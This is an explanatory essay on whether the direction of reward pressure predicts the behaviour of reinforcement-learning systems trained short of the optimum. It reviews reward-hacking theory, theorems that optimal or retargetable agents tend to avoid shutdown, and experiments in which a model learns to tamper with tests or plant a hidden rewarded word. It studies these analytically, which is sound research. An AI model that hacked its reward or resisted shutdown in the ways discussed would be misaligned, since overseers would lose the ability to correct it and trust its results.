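# Whether the direction of optimization pressure matters when trained systems are far from optimal

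## The question and three answers to it

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system makes an attempt, a scoring rule turns the result into a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies use it in the later stages of building large language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys three common sources of reward for these models: ratings by people, ratings by another AI model, and automatic checks such as software tests.

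Suppose the owner of a delivery robot wants parcels to arrive quickly and nobody to get hurt. That is hard to measure, so the owner gives the robot one point for each parcel it delivers in an eight-hour shift. The points are a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the outcome the owner wants. The robot's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each available action, such as braking at a blind corner, in every situation the robot can meet. In most current systems, a neural network implements the policy, and training changes the numbers inside the network. An optimal policy collects at least as many points on average as any other policy.

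Mathematical work on AI risk is often about optimal policies, but trained systems rarely reach the optimum. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe convergence to suboptimal policies as a well-known issue in the field. They add that better optimization often changes behaviour in unexpected ways, and cite a simulated running robot that started cartwheeling and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. If the delivery robot's training stops well short of the optimum, how much can its owner infer about how it will drive from the rule of one point per parcel?

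### Which way training pushes

The training algorithm runs the current policy, compares the scores of its attempts, shifts the policy slightly towards whatever scored better, and repeats, often many thousands of times. Each update therefore depends on what the policy currently does rather than on a planned route to the optimum.

Some invented numbers show how far this can depart from a straight line to the optimum. Suppose that every collision costs the robot twenty minutes at a standstill, and that training passes through three policies:

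| Policy | Driving minutes per parcel | Collisions per shift (harm score) | Parcels per shift (proxy score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 24 | 0 | 20 |
| Half-trained and reckless | 10 | 6 | 36 |
| Optimal: fast and careful | 11.5 | 1 | 40 |

The parcel counts follow from the other columns. For instance, the reckless robot loses 120 of its 480 minutes to collisions and delivers one parcel every ten minutes in the remaining 360.

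The optimal policy stays the same throughout, and a straight path to it from the slow policy would add speed and care together. At first, though, all the pressure favours speed, because the slow robot has no collisions to avoid and so gains nothing from care. Care helps only once the robot drives fast enough to crash, when it adds four parcels a shift.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) shows that if a model's attempts at a prompt all earn roughly the same reward, the expected update from that prompt is close to zero, whether or not the reward is near its maximum. The result extends to PPO, a widely used training algorithm. An exploit that the model almost never tries therefore has almost no effect on the expected update, however much reward it would earn.

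*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) also shows geometrically how optimization pressure changes direction. It describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. For a problem with finitely many situations and actions, the achievable combinations of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and any reward function corresponds to a fixed uphill direction. A policy that starts inside the solid and climbs the proxy reward as steeply as possible moves straight in the proxy's direction until it hits a face. It then slides along that face in the direction that still increases the proxy most, and turns again at the next face.

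If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true one, the first segment of the path always improves the outcome the designers want. After the first turn, improvement is no longer guaranteed. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly such a path, which is a reasonable guess for small problems but much more speculative for a large neural network.

### Three answers

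What might be called the upper-bound view holds that a system short of the optimum is at most as dangerous as an optimal one, so designers can find the worst case by analysing optimal policies. Researchers seem to assume this more often than they argue for it, though several come close to stating it. Wang and colleagues write that high proxy reward accompanies genuine quality early in training, and that strong optimization later drives a model towards unusual outputs on which the scoring rule fails. Skalse and colleagues list limiting optimization among the ways to prevent reward hacking. Neither group claims that harm is greatest at the optimum.

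On the incentive view, an objective changes which behaviours are likely at every stage of training, however far the system is from optimal. Katja Grace defended a version of this view that concerns something slightly different from reward. She starts from "coherence arguments", according to which an agent with inconsistent preferences will waste what it values. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original fruit. An agent that avoids all such losses must act as if it maximized the expected value of some consistent scoring of outcomes.

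Rohin Shah had objected that coherence arguments rule nothing out, because any behaviour maximizes something. For example, a creature twitching on the floor maximizes a score that values exactly those twitches. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that the argument only has to make some behaviours more likely than others. Waste creates an incentive to remove it, and she thinks removing it will usually make a system look more goal-directed. She names three ways the incentive could act: the agent corrects itself, designers or selection procedures favour less wasteful agents, or wasteful agents lose out in competition.

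Selection for success is the route that most resembles training, but Grace does not develop it. She works through self-correction and expects the other two routes to be similar, but says she has not thought them through. She also does not claim to know how strong the force is, and points out that humans still have inconsistent preferences after hundreds of thousands of years.

Grace is more cautious still in a follow-up page, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which she is the primary author. An agent will correct itself only if it can notice the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to care, wants to fix it for that reason, and can change its own preferences. According to the page, the pressure may be so weak "as to be often irrelevant". So Grace gives the direction of the pressure but not its size. In reinforcement learning, the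 direction is easier to identify because the algorithm computes every update from reward. It is harder to determine how much that pressure achieves before training stops.

The unpredictability view is that falling short of the optimum makes a system harder to predict and gives no particular reason to think it safer. In *On "slack" in training*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that leaving more room in training for behaviour that earns less than the maximum allows more kinds of model, and he leans towards wanting less of that room. His view is compatible with Grace's, because a real but weak pressure would leave plenty of uncertainty about the result.

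### A bound on reward is not a bound on harm

By definition, an optimal policy π* earns at least as much average proxy reward J as any other policy π, so J(π) ≤ J(π*). The upper-bound view also assumes the same inequality for harm, H(π) ≤ H(π*), which does not follow from the definition. For example, the reckless robot earns less than the optimal one (36 parcels against 40) but has six times as many collisions.

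The view that the optimum is the worst case would be right in this example if a collision wasted five minutes instead of twenty. The reckless robot would then deliver 45 parcels and the careful one about 41, so the most dangerous of the three policies would also have the highest reward. Whether the view holds here depends on how much time an accident wastes, which is determined by the streets and repairs.

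On a stronger version of the view, every step back from the optimum leaves a system no more dangerous than before. This requires that harm never fall when proxy reward rises. A theorem in Skalse and colleagues shows how strict this condition is. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the rooms equally, but the proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, the two rewards never conflict.

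If a robot chooses its actions with some probability, as trained policies usually do, its points can rise while the number of clean rooms falls. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten averages 0.9 points and 1.9 clean rooms. Switching to cleaning only the attic raises its points to 1 and reduces the clean rooms to 1.

The theorem generalizes this. In any problem with finitely many situations and actions, two reward functions avoid conflict over all policies only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies close to the optimum does not relax this condition. Harm can take the place of the second reward function if it also adds up action by action. The ambitious form of the upper-bound view then holds across all policies only if harm and proxy reward rank every policy identically or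 one of them never varies.

Training visits only a few of those policies, though. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over any finite set of policies, there are always reward functions that differ without conflicting. They also grant that a hackable proxy is far from certain to produce hacking, because optimization may never reach the policies that cause trouble. So the upper-bound view can be right about a particular training run, but whether it is right is an empirical question about the path the run took, which can't be answered from the optimum alone.

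Some evidence favours it. In experiments on small artificial environments, Karwowski and colleagues increased the optimization of a proxy step by step. In 19.3% of cases the true reward rose and later fell, so stopping sooner would have been better. They also prove that a stopping rule can avoid the fall if the designers have a correct bound on the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward. If the bound is too optimistic, the resulting policy may at worst be as bad as one from unrestricted training.

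However, their measure can miss a temporary drop like the delivery robot's, because it compares the final true reward with the highest value along the way. Suppose the owner considers each collision as bad as delivering five fewer parcels. The three policies then have true rewards of 20, 6 and 35. The last is the highest, so the measure records no drop. Such dips may well be uncommon in small problems, since the true reward in these experiments typically rose steadily, or rose and then fell.

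Researchers who define reward hacking disagree along much the same line. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the no-conflict condition too restrictive and prefer a threshold for the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a formula for their definition, in which a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. With the slow robot as the reference, the points rule passes because its optimal policy earns a true value of 35, compared with 20 for the slow robot. It fails the stricter test of Skalse and colleagues because the step from slow to reckless raises the points from 20 to 36 while lowering the true value from 20 to 6. The threshold test does not detect this drop because it checks only the optimal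 policy against the reference.

### Four things an objective might predict

"The objective predicts behaviour" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support the others. The most modest meaning is that the objective predicts which behaviours will become more common. From the points rule, one can correctly predict that the slow robot will become faster. Predicting that it will also become more careful requires knowing that it has begun to crash.

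How soon a behaviour appears is a separate question, and the optimum can be nearly useless for answering it. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built a problem with at most three actions in each situation. They gave a basic training algorithm exact updates and a starting policy that was equally likely to choose each available action. The number of updates the algorithm needs to get reasonably close to the optimum still grows at least exponentially with how far ahead rewards matter. The problem is a chain of situations, and learning each one takes roughly the time for the one two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one situation takes 10,000 updates to learn, the situation two places later takes a million, and the one two places after that takes a billion. Li and colleagues designed the problem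 to be hard, and a related family of algorithms has much better guarantees. But the example shows that an objective can favour a behaviour from the outset and still not produce it within any realistic training run.

A further issue is how far a behaviour will spread by the time training stops. In the invented example, the optimum caps the robot's score at 40 parcels but doesn't cap its reckless driving, which rises from zero to six collisions a shift and then falls. Someone who knew only the start and end of the run would expect at most one collision a shift.

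Side effects are the hardest of the four to predict from an objective. The robot got one point per parcel and none for hitting things. Its collisions were a by-product of speed, and to predict them the owner would have needed to know about brakes, corners and pedestrians, which are not part of the rule.

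## Theorems about power-seeking, and whether they reach trained agents

Grace answered Shah that an argument about incentives only has to show that some behaviours are more likely than others. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019, published at a conference in 2021), which Shah co-authored, made "more likely" exact by counting how many reward functions each behaviour maximizes. This count can differ between behaviours even if, as Shah had objected, every behaviour maximizes some reward function. The paper proves that in many decision problems, behaviours that keep options open maximize more reward functions than the alternatives. Avoiding shutdown is one such behaviour, because an agent that is off has no options left.

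### Counting reward functions

Suppose the delivery robot has finished its last shift. It can dock, after which the owner will switch it off for good, or it can drive to a crossroads and then to one of three parking bays, A, B or C, where it will stay switched on. Suppose also that the robot is exactly optimal for its average reward over an endless future, so only the place where it ends up matters.

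The rewards 10, 5, 3 and 0 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. In six of them, being off gets the 10, so the optimal robot docks. In the other 18, one of the bays gets the 10, so the optimal robot drives on.

The general proof works by swapping rewards, which avoids having to list every case. Take any assignment that gives the highest reward to being off, and exchange that reward with the reward of each bay in turn:

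| Assignment | Off | Bay A | Bay B | Bay C | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 | Dock |
| Swap off and A | 5 | 10 | 3 | 0 | Drive on |
| Swap off and B | 3 | 5 | 10 | 0 | Drive on |
| Swap off and C | 0 | 5 | 3 | 10 | Drive on |

Each of the six assignments that favour docking produces three that favour driving on, and all eighteen are different. Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. Their theorem applies when a larger set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of a smaller set under some relabelling of the situations. In every orbit, at least as many reward functions then favour ending up in the larger set as in the smaller one. This is what "most reward functions" means in the paper, and it guarantees only a majority or a tie. The three-to-one ratio in the example needs a later theorem.

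The power of a situation is roughly the best average reward an agent could get from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the reward of each end state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2. The crossroads has a power of 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three draws.

The definition of an optimal policy does not guarantee that it seeks power, and the paper includes a counterexample. In it, one action leads to a situation with a power of 3/4 and another to a situation with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal twice as often. The first action offers more options, but reaching them takes a detour that is not worthwhile under most reward functions.

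"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also applies the theorem to Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but not the usual score. If Pac-Man is about to meet a ghost on the left, going left leads to a single "game over" screen, while the other directions leave thousands of possible end states open. Most reward functions therefore have optimal policies that avoid the ghost, including ones unrelated to eating pellets.

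### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers problems with finitely many situations and actions, in which the agent can see exactly which situation it is in. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent has a long horizon. A robot that was optimal only for the next step would compare the reward for being off with the reward for standing at the crossroads, and each is higher in half of the possible orderings.

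The count also gives every rearrangement of the rewards the same weight. Turner and colleagues point out that designers try to specify good reward functions, so some rearrangements are more likely than others. For example, an owner who puts a large reward on docking has deliberately picked one of the six rearrangements.

The assumption of exact optimality matters most here. The theorem links each reward function to its optimal policies and contains no training algorithm, updates or stopping point. It therefore implies nothing about a network after 10,000 updates on one particular reward function, not even that the network is less likely to avoid shutdown than an optimal policy. The paper expects its main conclusions to carry over to learned policies, but it warns that such policies are rarely optimal and that it has not proved that a superintelligent system would seek power.

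An appendix to the paper gives an example in which seeking power means something different for an optimal agent than for one that learns by trial and error. An agent stands at a fork with a very large number of actions, half of which lead left and half right. On the left, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, one leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth. An optimal agent has more options on the right, where it can reach three end states instead of two. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two actions that lead to the third and fourth end states. It can effectively reach only one end state on the right and two on the left, so for that agent seeking power means going left.

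Here the direction of power-seeking reverses as the agent learns. This is evidence against reading the theorem as an upper bound and expecting a half-trained agent to do a milder version of what the optimal one does.

### Replacing optimality with retargetability

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later dropped the assumption of optimality. It considers any procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function, that determines which of two sets of outcomes, A or B, the procedure makes more probable. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if every setting that favours A can be rearranged into one that favours B. If each setting that favours A can be rearranged in *n* different ways into settings that favour B, and no two of the resulting settings are the same, then every orbit contains at least *n* times as many settings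 that favour B as settings that favour A.

This is the swapping argument from the table, with *n* equal to three, and it doesn't require the robot to maximize reward. A half-trained robot might go to the end state with the highest reward 70% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time. It would then dock 70% of the time if being off had the highest reward, and 10% of the time otherwise. Docking is still the likelier choice in six of the 24 assignments and driving on in the other 18. Even a robot that always went to the end state with the lowest reward would drive on in 18 of them. A robot that docks whatever the rewards are is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

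The same arithmetic shows that the result may reveal little about how strongly an objective influences behavior. Averaged over all 24 assignments, the 70% robot, the optimal robot, and a robot that ignores reward and picks an end state at random all dock a quarter of the time. In this example, the robots tend to stay on, on average, entirely because there are three bays and one way to be off. Reward only determines which assignments lead to which choice.

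A critic of the theorems made a related objection to counting outcomes. Adding a few atoms to a room vastly increases its number of possible states, but nobody would expect an agent to prefer having the extra atoms for that reason.

Turner and Tadepalli then apply the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game in which the player collects keys and swords and rarely scores points. The player starts on a platform with five available actions, including climbing down a ladder. A simple learner tries actions for a fixed number of rounds, sometimes at random, and then chooses the one that seems to give the most reward. Turner and Tadepalli prove that this learner is retargetable from the ladder to the other four actions, with *n* equal to four. It is the closest thing in the paper to a partly trained system, because it may not have found the best action when its trials end.

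However, the result concerns first actions rather than their consequences. If the four actions other than the ladder all killed the player, a tendency to choose one of them would be a tendency to die, whereas an optimal policy for most rewards on later outcomes would take the ladder. Predicting power-seeking requires knowing that changing the reward can redirect the system between distant outcomes, which may not yet be true early in training.

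Turner and Tadepalli's analysis of leaving the first room illustrates the difference. They consider rewards that give a fixed value to each kind of item the player holds at the end. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, never leaves the first room under any of these rewards, so switching between them can't send it elsewhere. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can be redirected. The first room contains a key, and one of the others contains a sword. If every item has a different positive value and training produces a player that stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values produces a player that leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli think Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much more of the game, is probably even more retargetable.

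"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" (2022) speculates that better training methods are generally more retargetable, because people want methods that can teach many different tasks. It says the agents that existed at the time were not dangerous because they were too incompetent to learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist shutdown.

This is the best support the theorems offer for the incentive view, since the tendency appears once a learner can reach enough outcomes, well before it is optimal. But the DQN case also fits the upper-bound view, because the weaker learner stays put. The paper conjectures that, under conditions expected to be mild, a procedure that approaches one with a power-seeking tendency as it runs will have that tendency after some finite time. It gives no estimate of that time, but Li and colleagues' chain of situations, in which learning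 time grows at least exponentially, suggests that the time could be far longer than any real training run.

### Goals compatible with training

Retargetability compares many training runs with different rewards, but someone with one trained agent would rather know what that agent will do in new situations. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that training gives the agent a goal. They represent this goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one used in training. A goal is training-compatible if the agent's actions in the training situations are optimal under that reward function.

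One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both compatible with the rewards the agent receives. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level.

Suppose now that the agent arrives in a new situation where one action shuts it down and the others don't. Krakovna and Kramar make these assumptions:

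- The agent has learned a goal, and every training-compatible goal is equally likely.
- There are finitely many situations and actions, and no reward is negative.
- The agent gives enough weight to future reward.
- From the new situation, the agent can never get back to any situation that it visited in training.

Because of the last assumption, training does not constrain the rewards that a compatible goal assigns to the places the agent can now reach. Rearranging those rewards leaves the goal compatible, so the swapping argument applies again. The shutdown state gives its reward only once, while a place the agent can revisit gives its reward repeatedly. If each step counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, a place where the agent can stay from the next step onwards is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 times its reward. Shutdown can therefore be optimal only if its reward is at least ten times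 that of every such place. Swapping its reward with that of any one of these places makes staying there better than shutting down.

With *n* places of this kind, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That is 75% for three places and 99% for 99. The proof relies on the ban on negative rewards, because if the agent lost a point with every further step, it could stop the losses by shutting down.

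The fraction would be the same whether the agent had learned to deliver parcels or to collect coins, because training does not constrain the rewards in the new places at all. The setup supports the unpredictability view for almost everything the agent might do there. The exception is avoiding shutdown, where the prediction comes from the layout of the new environment and not from the training reward.

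Krakovna and Kramar's proof also still depends partly on optimality. It allows the agent to pursue the wrong goal, but assumes that the training algorithm finds an optimal policy on the training data and that the agent acts optimally for the learned goal in the new situation. Clark (2026) similarly writes in *The Veto Variable* that their result moves the idealization from optimality to training-compatibility without removing it. The proof doesn't cover an agent that pursues no consistent goal or pursues one imperfectly.

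### Objections and replies

Some critics think the conclusions are too weak even for ideal agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the leading defences of instrumental convergence, the idea that some means, such as survival or resources, are useful for very many goals. He concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that AI systems will disempower humanity.

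Clark discusses an earlier analysis by the philosopher Gallow, who found that agents with randomly chosen desires are biased towards certain choices but not guaranteed to make them. Gallow found a bias towards choices that leave more options open later, but none towards survival, and he put the odds that such an agent promotes its own survival at no better than even. Clark replies that his own argument doesn't depend on random desires, because shutting down too early hinders any goal that takes time to achieve. But he grants that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction", which is close to Grace's conclusion.

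A second group of objections is that the theorems leave out important facts about learning. One reader complained that Krakovna and Kramar treat the learning process as magic. Training changes the agent each time it processes data, so the order of events matters, and copies saved during training contain information about how the agent will later behave. Some goals may also be practically impossible for a given algorithm to learn, so a dangerous goal could be compatible with training and still have almost no chance of emerging.

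This objection undermines the equal weights but not the count. In the example with four end states, suppose that training is *k* times as likely to produce any given goal that favours docking as any given goal that favours driving on. The probability that the robot drives on is then 18/(18 + 6*k*), which is 75% if *k* is 1, 50% if *k* is 3 and 25% if *k* is 9. With a thousand bays instead of three, *k* would have to be a thousand for the odds to be even. Repeatedly training an agent to accept shutdown might well produce a bias of that size, but the theorems provide no way to estimate *k*.

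Turner, whose theorem Krakovna and Kramar had built on, argued that existing evidence contradicts their assumption about random goals. Researchers had trained a network to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network tended to head for that corner and also pursued the cheese to some extent. Turner reported that he had predicted roughly this in advance by assuming that networks acquire motivations tied to whatever accompanied reward in training. He argued that this behavior would be very unlikely if the network had a random goal compatible with its training, because such a goal could just as well reward sitting in the bottom left square.

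Krakovna agreed that the assumption is strong and may not hold. She also accepted that the set of compatible goals can't in general predict how a network behaves in new situations, but thought it could still predict a tendency to seek power. A system with the motivations Turner described would probably show some of that tendency too, she said, because power goes together with many of the things that training rewards. Another participant objected that a network needn't explicitly represent a reward function, as long as it behaves as if it were maximizing one. Turner answered that one can nearly always find such a function afterwards, and that the useful question is which assumption predicts behaviour beforehand. His argument is stronger on this point, at least for the maze, but one small network is weak evidence about trained systems in general.

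Turner and Krakovna came closer to agreement on language models. Turner thought the theorem did not apply to such models, and Krakovna said she had never meant it to. Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, and the theorem does not include one.

Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies a red herring for alignment. He added disclaimers to the 2019 paper, referring readers to his essay "Reward is not the optimization target". He thinks the retargetability paper is better for explaining concerns about power-seeking to other machine-learning researchers, because it at least might apply to realistic training. But he has also said he regrets the thousands of hours he spent on this work and sometimes imagines retracting one or both papers. He still thinks the probability that AI systems will seek power is reasonably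 large, but he objects that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem gives no valid argument for expecting it.

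## A hidden reward for one word in a small model

The theorems on power-seeking contain no training algorithm, so nobody can use them to work out when a behaviour will appear. For a very simple learner, we can work this out with some calculus.

Suppose a coding model can solve a task as intended, which works 80% of the time and so earns an average reward of 0.8. It can also exploit the task by tampering with the tests, which always works and earns 1.0. The optimal policy uses the exploit every time. The research group Geodesic used the same two rewards in a toy model of training.

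The learner stores one adjustable number, called a logit, for each option. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If the logits are equal, each option has a probability of 50%. If the intended option's logit is 4.6 higher, the exploit has a probability of about 1%. Training can therefore make the exploit more common only by narrowing this gap, called the log-odds.

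### How the starting share affects speed

Plain policy gradient, the most basic algorithm of this kind, moves the logits in whichever direction raises the average reward fastest. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the rate at which the logit of option *i* changes:

pᵢ × (rᵢ − J)

Here pᵢ is the option's current probability, rᵢ is its reward and J is the average reward of the current policy. If the exploit's probability is 1%, J is 0.802. The exploit's reward is almost 0.2 above this average, but its logit rises at a rate of only 0.01 × 0.198, or about 0.002, because the learner rarely tries it. The logit of the intended option falls at the same rate.

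In general, if the exploit has a share p, the gap closes at a rate of 0.4p(1 − p), and p grows at a rate of 0.4p²(1 − p)². The share appears squared because rarity slows growth twice. A rare option gets only small changes to its logit, and a given change to that logit adds little probability. The time the exploit needs to get from a starting share p₀ to half of all choices is

2.5 × [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)].

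This comes to about 270 units starting from a 1% share and about 2,530 starting from 0.1%. A unit is roughly one update at a learning rate of 1, or ten updates at a learning rate of 0.1. For rare exploits the term 1/p₀ dominates, so an exploit that is ten times as rare takes almost ten times as long. When the share starts at 0.1%, the learner spends 89% of the time reaching 1%.

A variant called the natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, rather than the logits as in the plain version. With this variant, the log-odds between two options change at a constant rate equal to the difference between their rewards. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives such an update for neural networks. The update corresponds to the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which types that do better than average spread through a population.

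With a difference of 0.2, the exploit takes ln(99)/0.2 ≈ 23 units to reach half of all choices if it starts at 1% of them. If it starts at 0.1%, it takes ln(999)/0.2 ≈ 35 units, only about 12 more, even though it is ten times as rare.

| Starting share of the exploit | Plain gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 270 | 23 |
| 0.1% | 2,530 | 35 |

The rewards and the optimum are the same in all four cases. But if training stopped after 100 units, the natural-gradient learner would use the exploit almost every time from either starting share. The plain learner would use it 1.6% of the time if it started at 1%, and about 0.1% of the time if it started at 0.1%.

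Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that under the plain gradient, every option with less than the highest reward eventually disappears. The optimum therefore correctly predicts where this learner ends up, but not how long it takes to get there.

### An exploit that grows and still falls behind

Most models start out failing at many tasks, so adding a useless third option that earns nothing is more realistic. If the intended option has a share of 30%, the exploit 0.1% and the useless option 69.9%, the average reward is 0.241, and the intended option and the exploit both earn well above that.

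Under the plain gradient, the exploit's share initially grows at a relative rate of about 0.07 per unit of time, and the intended option's at about 0.24. Almost all of the exploit's growth comes from the decline of the useless option, which frees up probability for the other options, while the exploit's own logit barely changes. Someone tracking only the exploit would see it becoming more common, even though it is becoming less common relative to the intended option. Under the natural gradient, the rates are 0.76 and 0.56, so the exploit grows faster than the intended option from the start.

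Under the plain gradient, the exploit then peaks at about 0.11%, around the time the intended option overtakes the useless one, and declines. Solving the equations shows that it falls to roughly eight in a million before recovering, and catches up with the intended option only after about 690,000 units, compared with 2,530 without the useless option. In any run of practical length, the exploit would seem to be disappearing, even though it is the optimal choice.

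Mei and colleagues simulated a similar case with three options worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy started with a 5% probability of choosing the best option, 1% for the second best and 94% for the worst, and it was close to optimal after 100 updates. They then swapped the first two probabilities. The best option became less likely at first, and the algorithm needed more than 7,000 updates to get away from the second-best one.

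They also prove that the common practice of adding a bonus for keeping choices random makes the policy converge much faster, though to a slightly different target. So a setting unrelated to the task can change how soon an exploit appears.

### Options with equal rewards

Reward also doesn't determine which of two equally good options a learner will settle on. Suppose options A and B both earn 1, a third earns nothing, and they start with shares of 20%, 10% and 70%. By the time the plain gradient has reduced the third option to 1%, A has about 92% and B about 7%. The ratio of A to B has grown from 2:1 to 14:1, despite their equal rewards. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the ratio always grows in such cases. Under the natural gradient, it would stay at 2:1.

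Real training uses a limited sample of attempts, so its outcome depends partly on luck. When Geodesic simulated this, learners that started with equal shares of the two best options ended up with very different mixtures, depending on what they tried in the first few steps. With the rewards of 0.8 and 1.0, some starting points that were safe under exact updates occasionally led to the exploit because the learner sampled it early. This gives the unpredictability view a concrete mechanism. Geodesic warns that its toy models don't prove that the same effects occur in language models.

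A language model has a billion or more shared parameters rather than a separate logit for "exploit", so changing the parameters for one kind of answer affects others. Barzdukas and colleagues built a case where the simple picture still holds. They taught Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to imitate two invented characters. Alice correctly answers multiple-choice questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while Bob does the reverse.

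After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone then made it almost always answer as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions differed only in their label. Training changed the shares of the two characters much as the formula predicts, but the model had been designed to have such shares.

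### Planting a word

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) is closer to a direct test of how starting frequency affects speed. The company, which provides tools for reinforcement learning, used Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters. It ran 100 training steps with a batch size of 128. The model had to write short texts, and the reward was

(1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score.

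The visible score measured how well the text met the stated requirements. The hidden score was 1 if the text contained a planted word and 0 otherwise, and *w* set its weight. The prompt never mentioned the hidden score, so the model could learn to use the word only by producing it and getting a higher score. The exploit is easy to measure because a program can check for the word.

In one set of runs, the prompt asked for a story about an ancient forest. Prime Intellect measured how often each of six words appeared before training, then ran a separate experiment for each word. The last two columns below are calculated from the two formulas, assuming that stories with and without the word earn the same visible score. The formulas don't determine the length of a step, so both columns are scaled to match the result for "midnight".

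| Planted word | Frequency before training | Measured steps to 50% | Natural gradient | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 23 | 56 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 | 84 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 | 28 | 161 |

"Tuesday" was in 47.7% of stories at step 100 and still rising, so it probably needed only a few more steps.

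The natural gradient fits the two more common words, while the three rarest fall between the formulas. Prime Intellect describes the relationship above 1% as log-linear, with each doubling of the starting frequency saving three to five steps, which is the pattern the natural gradient produces. Below 1%, the relationship seems to steepen in the post's own figures, apart from the near-tie between "ocean" and "copper", although Prime Intellect describes it as flattening. "Tuesday" was half as common as "copper" and took at least 55 steps longer, which is more like the plain gradient, where rarity adds a great many steps.

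An intermediate result is unsurprising. The post doesn't name its training algorithm, but Prime Intellect's default, described in *Bring Your Own Algorithms*, resembles the plain formula: it subtracts the average reward for the same prompt and doesn't rescale the result. But the software that applies the updates often enlarges weak signals and shrinks strong ones, which would help rare words.

The data are also too limited to choose between more refined formulas. All six starting frequencies correspond to whole numbers of stories out of 640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single story. If so, its true frequency is very uncertain, because a word with a true frequency of 0.47%, the measured rate for "ocean", would appear in at most one of 640 stories about 20% of the time.

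The words also differ in how well they fit the stories. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, for instance as a copper key, and rewarding it changed little else. Rewarding "Tuesday" shifted the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. Prime Intellect thinks the model had moved from fairy tales to more specific adventure stories, in which a day of the week is less out of place. Nobody could have predicted the increase in "iron" from the hidden reward alone.

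The experiment is evidence that a word found in roughly one story in 600 can take over within about 100 steps. That is a narrower claim than Prime Intellect's conclusion that there is "no rarity floor" for exploits. If the batch size counts individual stories, a whole run produces 12,800, and "Tuesday" would appear in about 20 of them even if its frequency never rose. An exploit with a starting frequency of one in a million would have only about a 1% chance of appearing. The company itself says an exploit needs a nonzero starting probability and some variation in the hidden score within a batch to spread.

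### How the difficulty of the task changes the timing

A second set of runs kept "silver" as the planted word and varied the visible task. The prompt asked for a short text about the benefits of exercise that met a list of formal requirements, such as exactly five sentences, no commas and no capital letters. Prime Intellect changed how many requirements counted and how it combined them into the visible score.

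| How the visible score worked | What happened to it | Steps until "silver" reached 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All requirements at once, or nothing | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
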